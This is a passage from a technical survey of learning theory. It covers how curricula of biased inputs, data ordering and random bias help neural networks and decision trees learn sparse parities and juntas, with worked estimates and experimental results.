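The training procedure is further from common practice. It trains the layers separately, and the theorems state only that suitable initial weights and learning rates exist. The learning rate in the biased stage must also be large enough to turn a small difference in the gradient into a large difference in the weights. In their 2023 work on mixed inputs, Abbe and colleagues point out that earlier formal results depended on large learning rates and one-step arguments, and they prove a version with bounded learning rates for a curriculum drawn from one fixed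 dataset.

Learning does not seem to require these conditions. In their 25-bit experiment, Medvedev and colleagues trained both layers together, with standard initial weights and a constant learning rate of 0.01. They used an odd k, and training on the mixture still worked when they flipped 2% or 5% of the labels. The experiment covered only one problem size, so it doesn't show how the required training grows with d.

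The oracle is a stronger assumption because it gives the learner control over its data, which can make the problem trivial. A learner that can request the label of any input can start with all +1s and switch one bit at a time to −1. The label changes exactly when the switched bit is relevant, so without label noise 100 requests are enough to find S among 100 bits. The oracle of Cornacchia and Mossel is weaker, since the learner chooses only a bias and the inputs are then random. A purpose-built algorithm can still find S easily with this oracle, and the theorems show that gradient descent on a two-layer network can find it too.

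Medvedev and colleagues study a framework in which someone chooses a training distribution without knowing the target function, and the learner then receives random labeled examples from it. They show that if the choice of distribution may be random and the learner may use any algorithm, this is as powerful as submitting a list of inputs for labeling before seeing any labels, apart from a small increase in the number of examples. A learner that can choose each input after seeing the earlier labels may be more powerful.

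It is important that the distribution be chosen without knowledge of the target. Medvedev and colleagues proved that without this requirement, any function computed by a small circuit becomes learnable in a rather empty sense. The frequencies of certain inputs can encode the circuit, and a specially built network can decode it without using the labels. They describe this as a form of cheating. Giving all bits the same bias does not encode the circuit in this way.

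The bias does not have to depend on k. Medvedev and colleagues use p = 1 − 1/d in half of the training data and uniform inputs in the other half. For d = 100, this gives μ = 0.98 in the biased half, where the covariance of a relevant bit with the label is 0.027 for a 20-parity and still 0.005 for the parity of all 100 bits. A simple algorithm that compares each bit with the label then learns a parity of any size from about d² examples and in about d³ operations, again ignoring logarithms. With random label noise, learning takes more examples and computation but is still possible. For gradient descent on a two-layer network, their bound on the number of examples and steps is about d^9, and their proof still requires layer-wise training and initial weights that depend on k.

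Medvedev and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent also holds for any test distribution. Cornacchia and Mossel's guarantee covers only uniform inputs, because they fit the second layer to uniform inputs, which rarely have very few or very many −1s. Medvedev and colleagues replace the uniform half of the data with inputs whose Hamming weight is equally likely to be any number from 0 to d, so the training data cover the whole alternating pattern.

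Long before this work on curricula, *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) studied how to learn juntas, functions that depend on only k of their input bits, from oracles at several biases. For any k-junta that is not constant, there are at most k − 1 biases at which single-bit tests miss every relevant bit, so a learner with oracles at k different biases can detect a relevant bit with at least one of them. With only t oracles, the learner has to test groups of about k/t bits (groups of 10 for a 20-junta and two oracles), and its running time grows as d^(k/t). For a parity, single-bit tests with one oracle at a suitable bias are enough.

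A random walk that flips one bit at a time can supply training data without an oracle. Each input considered alone can be uniform, so the training inputs can have the same distribution as the test inputs. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* proves that a two-layer ReLU network with about d neurons can learn any k-parity from such a walk in about d steps, for constant k, if the loss compares successive examples. In an experiment with a 5-parity, a network trained this way reached high accuracy on uniform test inputs.

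### Training with and without the curriculum

Cornacchia and Mossel tested the curriculum by training a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a 20-parity of 100 bits, starting with inputs at p = 39/40 and later switching to uniform ones. The network learned the parity within 16,000 epochs. When trained only on uniform inputs, the same network had learned nothing after 25,000 epochs.

The hinge-loss theorem requires about d² hidden neurons, which is 10,000 before constants when d = 100, but the network in this experiment had only 100. The theorem therefore seems to require far more neurons than necessary, at least for this parity. The failure without a curriculum is expected given the lower bound. The experiment covered only one training budget, but with an estimated signal of 10^−19, a somewhat longer run would probably not have helped.

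In the two-stage run, the error on uniform test inputs stayed at one half until the switch to uniform training inputs. The network then learned the parity, while a network trained only on uniform inputs did not. The biased stage therefore helped, even though it did not reduce the error on uniform test inputs while it lasted.

Cornacchia and Mossel also tried a continuous curriculum, in which p moves gradually towards 1/2 during training. The error on uniform inputs then fell gradually, rather than only after a switch. This fits the table of −1s above. The 20 relevant bits contain two −1s on average at p = 0.9, five at p = 0.75 and ten at p = 0.5. As the bias weakens, the training inputs cover more of the alternating pattern and become more like the test inputs.

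Two stages are enough to learn a plain parity, so the continuous version is not theoretically necessary. It may help with functions whose rule changes as the inputs become less biased.

### Hamming mixtures

Cornacchia and Mossel constructed Hamming mixtures to find out where curricula fail. A Hamming mixture is the parity of one set of bits, S, when the input has low Hamming weight, and an unrelated parity, over a set V, when the weight is above a threshold. For example, the label of a 100-bit input might be the parity of the first 20 bits (S) if at most 20 of the 100 bits are −1, and the parity of the next 20 bits (V) otherwise.

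The curriculum that learned the plain 20-parity does not work here. At p = 39/40, fewer than one input in a trillion has more than 20 −1s, so the biased stage trains the network only on the parity over S. About one uniform input in two billion has 20 or fewer, so the uniform stage trains it only on the parity over V. After the biased stage, the first layer passes on the sum of the bits in S. On uniform inputs, every function of those bits has zero correlation with the parity over V, so no choice of second-layer weights does better than guessing. If the first layer keeps training, it must learn V from uniform inputs, which is the original hard problem.

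A weaker bias in the first stage could fix this example. With 25% of the bits at −1, most inputs would be above the threshold and would follow the parity over V. But the new curriculum would fail on a mixture with its threshold at 40%. Adding more stages doesn't solve the problem. If a curriculum starts with few −1s and approaches the uniform distribution, someone who knows all the biases can place the threshold between the last biased stage and the uniform one. Most inputs in every biased stage then follow the parity over S, and most inputs follow the parity over V only in the uniform stage.

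The number of stages matters because, at a given bias, the share of −1s in an input varies by only about 1/√d around its average. If the number of stages stays fixed while d grows, the gaps between their averages become wide compared with this variation, and a threshold in the last gap separates the stages on either side almost perfectly. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that no curriculum with a bounded number of stages helps with all Hamming mixtures. To close every gap, the number of stages would have to grow roughly as √d.

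Easy cases therefore help only if they share enough of their rule with the hard cases. For this curriculum, sharing the relevant bits can be enough, because the biased stage identifies those bits and the uniform stage learns how the label depends on them. Suppose the label were the parity over S at low weight and its opposite at high weight. The biased stage would still find S, and the second layer would learn the reversed pattern from uniform inputs. A Hamming mixture defeats the curriculum because its hard cases depend on different bits from its easy cases.

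The result in *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* does not answer this question either, because it covers functions of k bits, and a Hamming mixture depends on all d bits through the input's Hamming weight.

Cornacchia and Mossel conjectured that curricula with an unbounded number of stages can learn Hamming mixtures efficiently. The intuition is that a continuous curriculum has no gaps between stages where the threshold could fall, so training will pass through inputs that lie just above the threshold and are still biased. These inputs could reveal V.

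The intuition is convincing for low thresholds. If V has 20 bits and the threshold is 5%, a stage with 10% of the bits at −1 has μ = 0.8, and a bit in V has a covariance of about 0.005 with the label. But with a 30% threshold, V becomes visible only when μ has fallen to about 0.4. The covariance is then about 2 × 10^−8, and detecting it takes on the order of 10^15 examples. A continuous curriculum that relied on single-bit correlations would be slow whenever V is large and the threshold is high. A proof of the conjecture that covers those cases would need another source of information about V.

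Cornacchia and Mossel first posted the paper in January 2023 and still presented the conjecture as open in their April 2024 revision. Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation since.

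## When the order of a fixed dataset matters and when the mixture is enough

A curriculum can beat ordinary training because its data is better or because it presents the same data in a better order. Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because only the network trained with the curriculum received biased inputs. A network trained on the same inputs in shuffled order might have learned just as quickly.

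*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between query access and random access. With query access, a learner can request new examples of a chosen kind at every stage. With random access, it receives one dataset and can choose only which of those examples to use at each stage. A fair test of order must give random access to both the learner that uses a curriculum and the one that doesn't.

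### One dataset and two schedules

Abbe and colleagues' 2023 work on mixed inputs compares an ordinary learner with a curriculum learner on the same dataset. A share ρ of the inputs are easy, meaning their bits have a mean μ above zero, and the rest are uniform. The ordinary learner draws every batch from the shuffled data. The curriculum learner trains only on easy inputs at first, then switches to the whole dataset.

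The easy inputs aren't marked, so the curriculum selects inputs with fewer than (1/2 − μ/4)d bits equal to −1, without using the labels or S. For d = 100 and μ = 0.98, the limit is 25.5. An easy input has one −1 on average, and only about one uniform input in 3.5 million falls below the limit, so the filter makes almost no mistakes. Filtering 10 million inputs of 100 bits took less than a second.

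### A separation in training steps

Abbe and colleagues prove that, with the curriculum, a two-layer ReLU network with as few as k+1 hidden neurons learns any k-parity with k constant in about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove this for the covariance loss, again training the two layers separately, but without the huge first step that the earlier proofs need. Each small step moves the relevant weights in a consistent direction, while sampling error moves all the weights at random. Over about d steps of size 1/d, the consistent movement adds up to a constant, while the random movement adds up to only about 1/√d.

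For shuffled data, they prove a limit on what noisy SGD can achieve with a fully connected network whose initial weights treat all input positions alike. After T steps, its accuracy is at most

1/2 + (T·P·A/τ) · √(1/"d choose k" + C·ρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B),

where P is the number of weights, A the clipping limit, τ the noise level, B the batch size and C a constant that depends only on k. The first term under the root comes from the hardness of uniform inputs. The second measures how much the easy inputs help, and the third allows for chance fluctuations in a finite batch.

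Suppose the network has about d weights, the clipping limit is constant and the noise is about 1/d. Then the factor in front of the root is about T·d². If ρ is about d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0, and B is at least 1/ρ², the last two terms make the root about as large as ρ. Accuracy can then exceed 1/2 by at most about T·d^(−1−δ), so noisy SGD needs about d^(1+δ) steps. The curriculum needs about d steps with the same noise and network size.

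Abbe and colleagues state this result for every k of at least 6, but their formula requires k to be at least 6 + 2δ. Otherwise the first term, which contributes about d^(−k/2) after taking the root, is larger than ρ. At k = 6, the formula does not rule out shuffled training succeeding in about d steps, so it gives no separation. At k = 7, δ can be as large as 1/2, and at k = 8 it can be as large as 1.

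For d = 100, k = 8 and δ = 1, only one input in 100 million is easy. Ignoring constants, the curriculum takes about 100 steps and shuffled training about 10,000.

This gap is polynomial and does not widen with k, while the computation needed to learn from uniform inputs alone grows as d^Ω(k). Shuffling dilutes the effect of the easy inputs but leaves them in the data, so learning does not become as hard as it is with uniform inputs alone.

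The lower bound is also limited to noisy SGD, whereas the guarantee for the curriculum holds with or without noise. No known technique gives a comparable bound for plain SGD, although Abbe and colleagues do not expect plain SGD to do better on ordinary networks. The lower bound also covers only networks with about d weights, which excludes most networks that people would use. The network in Abbe and colleagues' experiments has about 1.1 million weights for 100 input bits.

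The theorem also does not show that the curriculum saves data. The curriculum needs about dB/ρ examples, because it uses each example once and discards most of them in its first phase. The number of examples therefore grows as 1/ρ, even though the number of steps does not. At the batch size that the lower bound requires, the total is d/ρ³, or 10^26 examples for d = 100 and ρ = 10^−8. Smaller batches greatly reduce this total but weaken the lower bound for shuffled training. Abbe and colleagues have no lower bound on the number of examples that shuffled training needs.

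### How rare easy cases affect a correlation test

A rough calculation, not from Abbe and colleagues, shows how the value of filtering depends on ρ. Suppose a learner again compares the label with each bit in turn. On easy inputs, the averages of xᵢ·y for relevant and irrelevant bits differ by c = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), which is 0.0365 for k = 5 and μ = 0.98. Detecting this difference takes about 1/c² examples, ignoring constants and a factor logarithmic in the number of bits.

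- With filtering, the learner needs about 1/c² = 750 easy examples. To collect them, it needs a dataset of about 1/(ρc²) examples.
- With shuffling, uniform inputs contribute zero to both averages, so the difference shrinks to ρc. The learner then needs about 1/(ρ²c²) examples.

| share of easy inputs, ρ | examples with filtering | examples with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
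| 0.01 | 75,000 | 7.5 million |
| 0.001 | 750,000 | 750 million |
| 0.0001 | 7.5 million | 75 billion |

Filtering reduces the number of examples by a factor of 1/ρ, which is 100 when 1% of inputs are easy but only 2 when half are. The figures for filtering are conservative because about 95% of easy inputs have the label +1, so their labels vary less than the calculation assumes.

The shuffled data contain the same information as the filtered data. A learner that designs its own statistics could ignore every high-weight input and do as well as the filter. Shuffling hurts the simple test because the uniform inputs enter every average and add only noise. A gradient averaged over a whole batch has a similar problem, unless the network's neurons happen to respond mainly to low-weight inputs.

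### Experiments with a 5-parity

Abbe and colleagues tested both schedules on a parity of 5 bits out of 100, with μ = 0.98 and ρ between 0.0001 and 0.5. The curriculum trained on easy inputs until the training error fell below 0.01 and then on the whole dataset. The network had four hidden layers of 512, 1,024, 512 and 64 neurons. They trained all layers together using ordinary SGD on the squared error with batches of 64, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. This setup is much closer to common practice than the theorem's.

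They first varied the size of the training set from 10,000 to a million examples. Both schedules needed fewer examples when more of the inputs were easy. The difference between the schedules was largest at ρ = 0.01 and smaller at both lower and higher values of ρ.

The correlation test explains part of this pattern. Shuffled training gets enough easy inputs without a curriculum when ρ is high, while at very low ρ even the curriculum has too few. In a million examples with ρ = 0.0001, about 100 inputs are easy, and any given bit is −1 in only about one of them, so filtering for easy inputs helps almost not at all.

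But a network is not limited to testing single bits. The network here learned the parity from a million uniform examples with no easy inputs, so shuffled training never needed more than about a million examples, no matter how small ρ was. The estimate of 7.5 million for ρ = 0.01 therefore applies only to the correlation test.

In a second experiment, Abbe and colleagues counted training steps and drew fresh examples for every batch. The curriculum needed the same number of steps for every ρ, while shuffled training needed more as easy inputs became rarer. At ρ = 0.5, the curriculum was slower. These counts favour the curriculum somewhat, because its easy inputs came directly from the biased distribution. Filtering them from the mixture at ρ = 0.01 would take about 6,400 examples to fill one batch of 64.

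The curriculum's advantage also depended on the bias and the size of the parity. At ρ = 0.01, the curriculum needed fewer examples than shuffling when μ was 0.98 or 0.9, but not when μ was 0.02, where the supposedly easy inputs are almost uniform. It took fewer training steps even at μ = 0.5. Larger parities were much harder to learn with shuffling but only slightly harder with the curriculum, which learned every parity in the comparison from 100,000 examples.

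Abbe and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 65,536 neurons, using three loss functions. A six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also benefited, but less.

### Order or extra exposure

The curriculum of Abbe and colleagues changes the order of the examples and also trains more on easy inputs, since its first phase uses only those. In shuffled data with ρ = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains fewer than one easy input on average. One could instead repeat the easy examples, without any schedule, until they made up half of every batch. In the correlation test, this would require about as many examples as filtering, because the easy examples would again supply a large part of each average.

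Two results suggest that such a mixture would work for parities. Medvedev and colleagues trained a model that learned a 25-parity from equal parts biased and uniform inputs in no particular order, and Abbe and colleagues' curriculum was slower than shuffling at ρ = 0.5. Abbe and colleagues compared their curriculum only with plain shuffling, so their experiments do not show whether order would still help if easy examples had more weight. For parities, the case for a curriculum is therefore strongest when easy inputs are rare and training would not otherwise give them more weight, and order matters little when they are common.

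With equal numbers of easy and hard examples, the best order can also depend on other training choices. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) computes the order that gives the lowest final error in a simplified model. With a constant learning rate, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. When the learning rate could also change during training, easy to hard was best in every setting examined, and the optimal learning rate dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples. Comparing orders at a constant learning rate can therefore make one look worse than it is.

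*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (Shin and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) isolated the effect of order by comparing three schedules that trained equally often on each difficulty level: easy to hard, hard to easy, and a fixed mixture. The 12 synthetic tasks had 33 difficulty scales in total, each tested with three training budgets, for 99 conditions. Most of the models were small transformers trained from scratch.

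On the hardest level, easy-to-hard training beat the reverse order in 92 of the 99 conditions. The matched mixture had a similar average accuracy over all levels but did worse on the hardest level and better on the easiest. Order can therefore matter even when exposure is equal, at least for tasks with several levels of difficulty, mainly by shifting accuracy towards the hard cases. No schedule was best everywhere, and at the smallest budget, shuffled training with equal shares of every level had the best overall accuracy in 13 of 33 conditions. When Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned pretrained models on real data, the effects were much weaker and harder to separate.

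A mixture can also be enough when the easier examples show more of the intermediate steps. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning through Internalization* that transformers may learn from a single mixture of short and long worked solutions, without a schedule that gradually removes steps.

### Targets with several terms

Abbe and colleagues also tried three targets that add two products together, with ρ = 0.01 and μ = 0.98:

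| target | effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | reduces examples and steps |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁ | helps with the first product only |
| ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | hardly any benefit |

For the second target, they counted the steps until the squared error fell below 0.26. The missing term is always +½ or −½, so a network that has learned only the first product has an error of 0.25. Networks trained with the curriculum reached this partial solution sooner.

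Abbe and colleagues suggest that their curriculum mainly helps the network learn the shortest product faster. This fits all three cases. In the first target, the longer product adds only one new bit, so it is easy to learn once the network has learned the shorter one. In the second, the other product adds six new bits. In the third, the shortest product has only two bits and is already easy to learn from uniform inputs, so the curriculum has little to speed up.

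The easy inputs carry information about the other bits. In the second target, x₆ has a covariance of about 0.018 with the output on these inputs, roughly half that of x₁. A correlation test on them could therefore find all eleven bits. The network must have difficulty using this information or keeping it after the switch to the full dataset. Abbe and colleagues propose two possible remedies: adding stages with gradually rising Hamming weight, or selecting examples according to the network's progress.

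### A curriculum of growing Hamming weight

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues had already developed the degree curriculum, in which the weight of the examples (their number of −1s) gradually rises. The model first trains on the examples with at most a few −1s until the average error falls below a threshold. The limit then rises, and the process repeats until the training set includes the whole dataset.

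The method builds on a result about what low-weight examples leave undetermined. If every training input has at most r bits equal to −1, exactly one polynomial of degree at most r agrees with the parity on all such inputs. Let s be the number of −1s among the k relevant bits. For r = 1, the polynomial is

1 + (x₁ − 1) + … + (x_k − 1) = 1 − 2s.

The polynomial for r = 1 gives the correct labels, +1 and −1, for s = 0 and s = 1, but for s = 2 it gives −3 instead of +1. Raising the limit to r = 2 adds the product (xᵢ − 1)(xⱼ − 1) for every pair of relevant bits. Each pair of −1s contributes 4, which corrects the value at s = 2 to +1. At s = 3 the new polynomial gives 7 instead of −1, which the next stage has to correct.

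Each time the limit rises by one, the polynomial therefore gains products that are one bit longer and built from bits it already contains. A network that followed these polynomials would climb a staircase. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved that certain simplified networks tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits their data, and observed the same tendency in transformers. The tendency was weaker in ordinary fully connected networks, especially at high learning rates. The researchers' curriculum experiments used a fully connected network, so the staircase is a plausible but unproven explanation of the results.

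Abbe, Bengio and colleagues tested the degree curriculum on the full parities of 16 and 30 bits. The limit rose from 4 to 8, 12 and then 16 for 16 bits, and by one at a time for 30 bits. The curriculum and ordinary training used the same uniformly drawn examples and the same settings, including a learning rate chosen to suit ordinary training. On 16 bits, the curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. On 30 bits, ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples, while the same network learned the parity with the curriculum.

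In one respect, this is stronger evidence for order than the experiments with mixed inputs, because nobody added easy examples. The few low-weight inputs occurred by chance. Among 100,000 uniform inputs of 30 bits, about three have at most four −1s, about 260 have at most seven, and about 4,900 have at most ten. The first three stages would usually contain no examples, so most of the climb must take place at moderate weights. The comparison still does not equalize exposure, because early stages repeat the low-weight examples.

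Learning a full parity also doesn't require finding the relevant bits, since every bit is relevant. For a sparse parity among 100 bits, a uniform dataset would contain very few low-weight inputs (those with few −1s) to put first. Even 10 million uniform inputs would include only about three with 25 or fewer −1s. For this reason, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues expect the degree curriculum to work better with query access, where the learner can request low-weight examples.

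## Random bias and how rare the hard cases are

In the training schemes described so far, researchers chose the bias deliberately. Cornacchia and Mossel matched it to the number of relevant bits, and Medvedev and colleagues matched it to the length of the input. If almost any bias worked as well, the hardness of parities would be specific to uniform data, and learners would rarely encounter it. Theorists test this idea by drawing the bias at random.

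### Smoothed analysis

The approach, called smoothed analysis, comes from the study of linear programming. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear programs, takes exponential time on some specially built inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this difference with a model in which an adversary picks the problem and each of its numbers is then shifted by a small random amount. The expected running time in this model is polynomial, so the slow inputs must be so rare that a small shift almost always leads away from them.

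Kalai and Teng (2008), in *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions*, applied it to learning. A decision tree reads one bit at a time, using each value to choose the next bit, until it reaches a leaf with a label. The adversary chooses a tree and, for every bit, the probability of a +1. A random shift of up to c then changes each probability independently, and the learner receives labeled examples from the shifted distribution. The adversary chooses the tree before the shift, so it cannot fit the tree to the final bias.

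For any constant c, Kalai and Teng's algorithm learns every tree in time polynomial in the number of bits and leaves, with high probability over the shift and the examples. Drawing each probability from between 0.49 and 0.51 is enough. No polynomial-time algorithm was known for the same trees on exactly uniform inputs. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls this obstacle the "junta barrier". Small trees can compute any junta of log₂ d bits (any function of that many relevant bits), so a fast algorithm for learning trees would also learn those juntas quickly.

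The algorithm writes the tree as a sum of products of centred bits. After a random shift, whenever a product has a large coefficient, all the smaller products contained in it very probably have noticeable coefficients too. This in effect gives a typical tree a staircase structure, so the learner can start from single bits and extend only the products it has already found.

How small the biases can usefully be depends on d. Kalai and Teng remark that if every probability were within about 1/√d of one half, learning would probably be as hard as on uniform inputs. The interval from 0.49 to 0.51 extends beyond that range only when d exceeds 10,000. For a 5-parity, biases from this interval typically give a relevant bit a covariance of about 4 × 10^−9 with the label. By comparison, a network with 100 uniform input bits gets a signal of about 10^−4 without any bias.

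*Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) extended the model to other classes of logical formulas and to data that no decision tree fits perfectly. But all these algorithms were designed for the proofs and differ a lot from the ones practitioners use.

### Greedy decision trees

ID3, a common algorithm for building decision trees, splits the data on the bit most informative about the label, then repeats this within each part. On uniform inputs labeled by a parity, no single bit is informative, so ID3 picks irrelevant bits as readily as relevant ones.

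Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, proved that this failure occurs only for distributions close to uniform. If every bit's probability of being +1 is at least some constant away from 0, 1/2 and 1, ID3 learns any parity of log₂ d bits exactly, in polynomial time. The biases need not be random, and different bits can be biased in different directions. The covariance of a relevant bit with the parity contains the product of the other relevant bits' means, which is nonzero because none of those means is zero.

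For other juntas, the covariance is a sum of such products, and the products can cancel. Suppose the label depends on whether exactly one of three bits is −1, and each bit is −1 with probability 1/3. If the first bit is −1, the other two must both be +1, which has probability 4/9. If the first bit is +1, exactly one of the other two must be −1, which also has probability 4/9. No single bit is therefore informative about the label, although the inputs are biased. For general juntas, Brutzkus and colleagues add a random shift, which makes such an exact cancellation very unlikely. With the shift, ID3 learns any junta of log₂ d bits without error.

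They conjectured that the same would hold for all trees of depth log₂ d. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. It starts from a function that uses k address bits to select one of 2^k memory bits and outputs the selected bit. Each address bit is then replaced with the parity of several new bits, which makes every new bit less informative than the memory bits. A greedy algorithm therefore splits on the memory bits first, and its tree must reach a depth of about 2^k to be accurate, although a tree of depth proportional to k computes the function.

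This happens for every bias that keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so no random shift within that range helps. Yet Kalai and Teng's algorithm learns the same functions in polynomial time from most shifted distributions, so how rare the hard cases are depends on the learner as well as the data. Blanc and colleagues also built functions that agree with a k-junta on all but a tiny share of inputs but that greedy trees still fail to learn. The guarantee for juntas can therefore fail when a function depends almost, but not quite, entirely on a few bits.

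### Random means for a neural network

Brutzkus and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can learn juntas with neural networks in the smoothed setting. Cornacchia and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can when the number of relevant bits k stays fixed as d grows. They draw each bit's mean independently and uniformly from [−η, η], where η is at most 3/4, instead of letting an adversary choose a starting bias.

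To see why this helps, pick a relevant bit xⱼ and write the target as xⱼ·g + h, where g and h depend only on the other relevant bits. Since the bits are independent, the covariance of xⱼ with the target is

(1 − μⱼ²) · (average of g).

The average of g is a polynomial of degree at most k−1 in the means of the other relevant bits. For a parity, it is simply the product of those means. A polynomial that is not identically zero rarely comes close to zero at a random point, and a standard inequality makes this precise. The probability that the covariance is smaller than about ε·η^(k−1) is at most of order ε^(1/k). (The threshold also contains the square root of the bit's influence, which for a target with values ±1 is the chance that flipping the bit changes the output on a uniform input.)

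Each bit needs its own mean, because a bias common to all bits can leave a relevant bit undetected. For example, suppose a function outputs x₂ when x₁ is +1 and x₃ when x₁ is −1. The covariance of x₁ with this function is (1 − m₁²)(m₂ − m₃)/2, where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the means. This is zero when m₂ = m₃, so a test that checks one bit at a time cannot detect x₁ under any common bias. Independent random means avoid this problem because they are almost never equal.

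The training in their theorem resembles the two-stage scheme for parities, but both stages use inputs with the same bias:

1. The first layer takes one gradient step with the covariance loss on a batch of about d² examples. Each weight ends up proportional to its bit's covariance with the target, plus sampling error. The large batch keeps the error on each irrelevant weight below about 1/d, so that the errors stay small even when they add up over all d bits.
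2. The neurons receive new random thresholds, which stay fixed, and the second layer trains on a standard convex loss such as the squared error.

Random means also help in the second stage. Equal weights are enough for a parity, but a general junta may give a different output for each of the 2^k patterns of its relevant bits. With random means, the relevant weights generally differ, and with high probability the weighted sum takes a different value for each pattern. Neurons with thresholds between these values can then compute any function of the k bits.

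Ignoring logarithms and constants, about d² examples are enough for every k-junta, whatever its leap. On uniform inputs, the hardest k-juntas need about d^(k−1) examples with the known methods, so d² is an improvement when k is at least 4. The theorem's bounds also depend on η and k. At η = 0.5, each additional relevant bit doubles the bound on neurons and quadruples the bound on steps.

### A test on a function with leap 3

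Cornacchia and colleagues tested random bias on the target

x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆.

They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons, using ordinary SGD on the squared error with batches of 64. They trained both layers together, which is closer to common practice than the theorem's procedure. They compared η = 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and repeated each experiment ten times.

With 50 uniform input bits (η = 0), the error fell sharply at first and then stalled. The network could find x₁ immediately because x₁, unlike the other five bits, correlates with the target. As η increased, the plateaus gradually disappeared and training became faster. The team also varied d from 50 to 175 and counted the epochs until the test error fell below 0.01. The number of epochs grew more slowly with d when η was larger.

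The experiment supports the prediction that random bias removes plateaus, but the network probably did not find all six bits from their individual covariances. At η = 0.5, the typical covariance of x₄ with the target is only about 0.0003, because it contains the product of five random means. Once a network has found the first three bits, it can detect the product of the four centred bits z₁z₂z₃z₄, whose coefficient μ₅μ₆ is typically about 0.05. The target is also partly a staircase before any bias is added, so it is an easier test than a 6-parity alone.

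A similar result covers inputs from a Gaussian distribution and targets that depend on a single unknown direction in d dimensions. Learning some of these targets takes a number of examples that grows as a high power of d. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that randomly shifting the inputs' mean reduces this to about d(log d)² examples when only the direction is unknown and the function's shape is given. Along any given direction, the shift in their main theorem is typically as large as the spread of the data.

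### How strong the random signal is

The theorem treats the factor η^(k−1) as a constant, which it is for fixed k, but the factor shrinks quickly as k grows. At η = 0.5 and k = 20, it equals 0.5^19, or about 2 × 10^−6. The signal of a parity is usually even smaller, because it is a product of k−1 means, and this figure assumes that every mean is as far from zero as possible. Most random means are closer to zero.

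The following table shows the covariance at η = 0.5 if all the other relevant bits had a mean of 0.5, and the median covariance over random means. Both omit the factor 1 − μⱼ², which lies between 0.75 and 1. The last column is 1 divided by the square of the median, a rough estimate of how many examples a learner needs to detect the signal.

| relevant bits, k | all means 0.5 | random means, median | examples needed |
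|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 460 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 3 × 10^−7 | 9 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−14 | 4 × 10^27 |

At k = 5, random bias is a real improvement on uniform inputs, which require about 100 million examples at d = 100 by the same kind of estimate. At k = 20, it reduces the estimate from 10^38 examples to about 10^27, which is still far too many to be practical. With the bias that Cornacchia and Mossel chose for the 20-parity, a few thousand examples were enough. So learning long parities requires a suitable amount of bias, whether by design or by luck.

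The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how large a random bias must be to matter. Each additional relevant bit typically multiplies the biased signal by η/e, or about 0.37η, and the uniform signal by 1/√d. The biased signal is stronger when η is above about e/√d, which is 0.27 for d = 100 and 0.027 for d = 10,000. This agrees with Kalai and Teng's warning about shifts of order 1/√d. Cornacchia and colleagues also note that if η shrinks fast enough as d grows, learning becomes as hard as it is with uniform inputs.

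The claim that hard cases are rare thus applies to large d with k and η fixed, and to biases drawn uniformly from an interval. Kalai and Teng defend the model by arguing that nobody believes an adversary really chooses learning problems. This is reasonable, but whether the biases in real data are of a useful size is an empirical question.

### Error on biased and on uniform inputs

Cornacchia and colleagues trained and tested on inputs with the same random bias, both in the theorem for juntas and in the experiment on them. Kalai and Teng also measured error on the shifted distribution. These results show that slightly different problems are easy, but not whether the learner has solved the original problem on uniform inputs. With the strong bias used for the 20-parity, a rule could fit nearly all biased inputs and still do no better than guessing on uniform ones.

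The gap is much less serious when k is small and η is moderate. Any pattern of the relevant bits has probability 2^(−k) on uniform inputs and at least ((1−η)/2)^k on biased ones. If the trained network depends almost only on the relevant bits, moving to uniform inputs can therefore increase its average error by at most a factor of about (1−η)^(−k). For k = 5, this factor is 1.7 at η = 0.1 and 32 at η = 0.5, so a somewhat longer training run on biased inputs can offset the increase. For k = 20 and η = 0.5, the factor is about a million. ID3 avoids the gap when it learns a junta without error, because every input has nonzero probability, so a tree with zero error must match the target everywhere.

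The Gaussian theorem for a known function covers an algorithm that uses shifted inputs until it has some correlation with the hidden direction, then continues on unshifted ones. The curriculum for parities follows the same order, but with a designed bias instead of a random shift.

Training on the test distribution can also fail. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of functions are learnable from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. Training on a random walk over uniform inputs avoids having to choose between the two. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* extends its guarantee for this method from parities to all k-juntas whose relevant bits have enough influence, and measures the error on uniform inputs.

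### A hard target for every bias

In the smoothed results, the target is fixed before the bias is drawn at random. The order matters because, for any bias known in advance, someone can construct a target that is hard at exactly that bias.

Suppose the target is (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent bits with means μ₁ and μ₂. The covariance of x₁ with the target is the variance of x₁ times the average of x₂ − μ₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so neither bit alone is correlated with the target.

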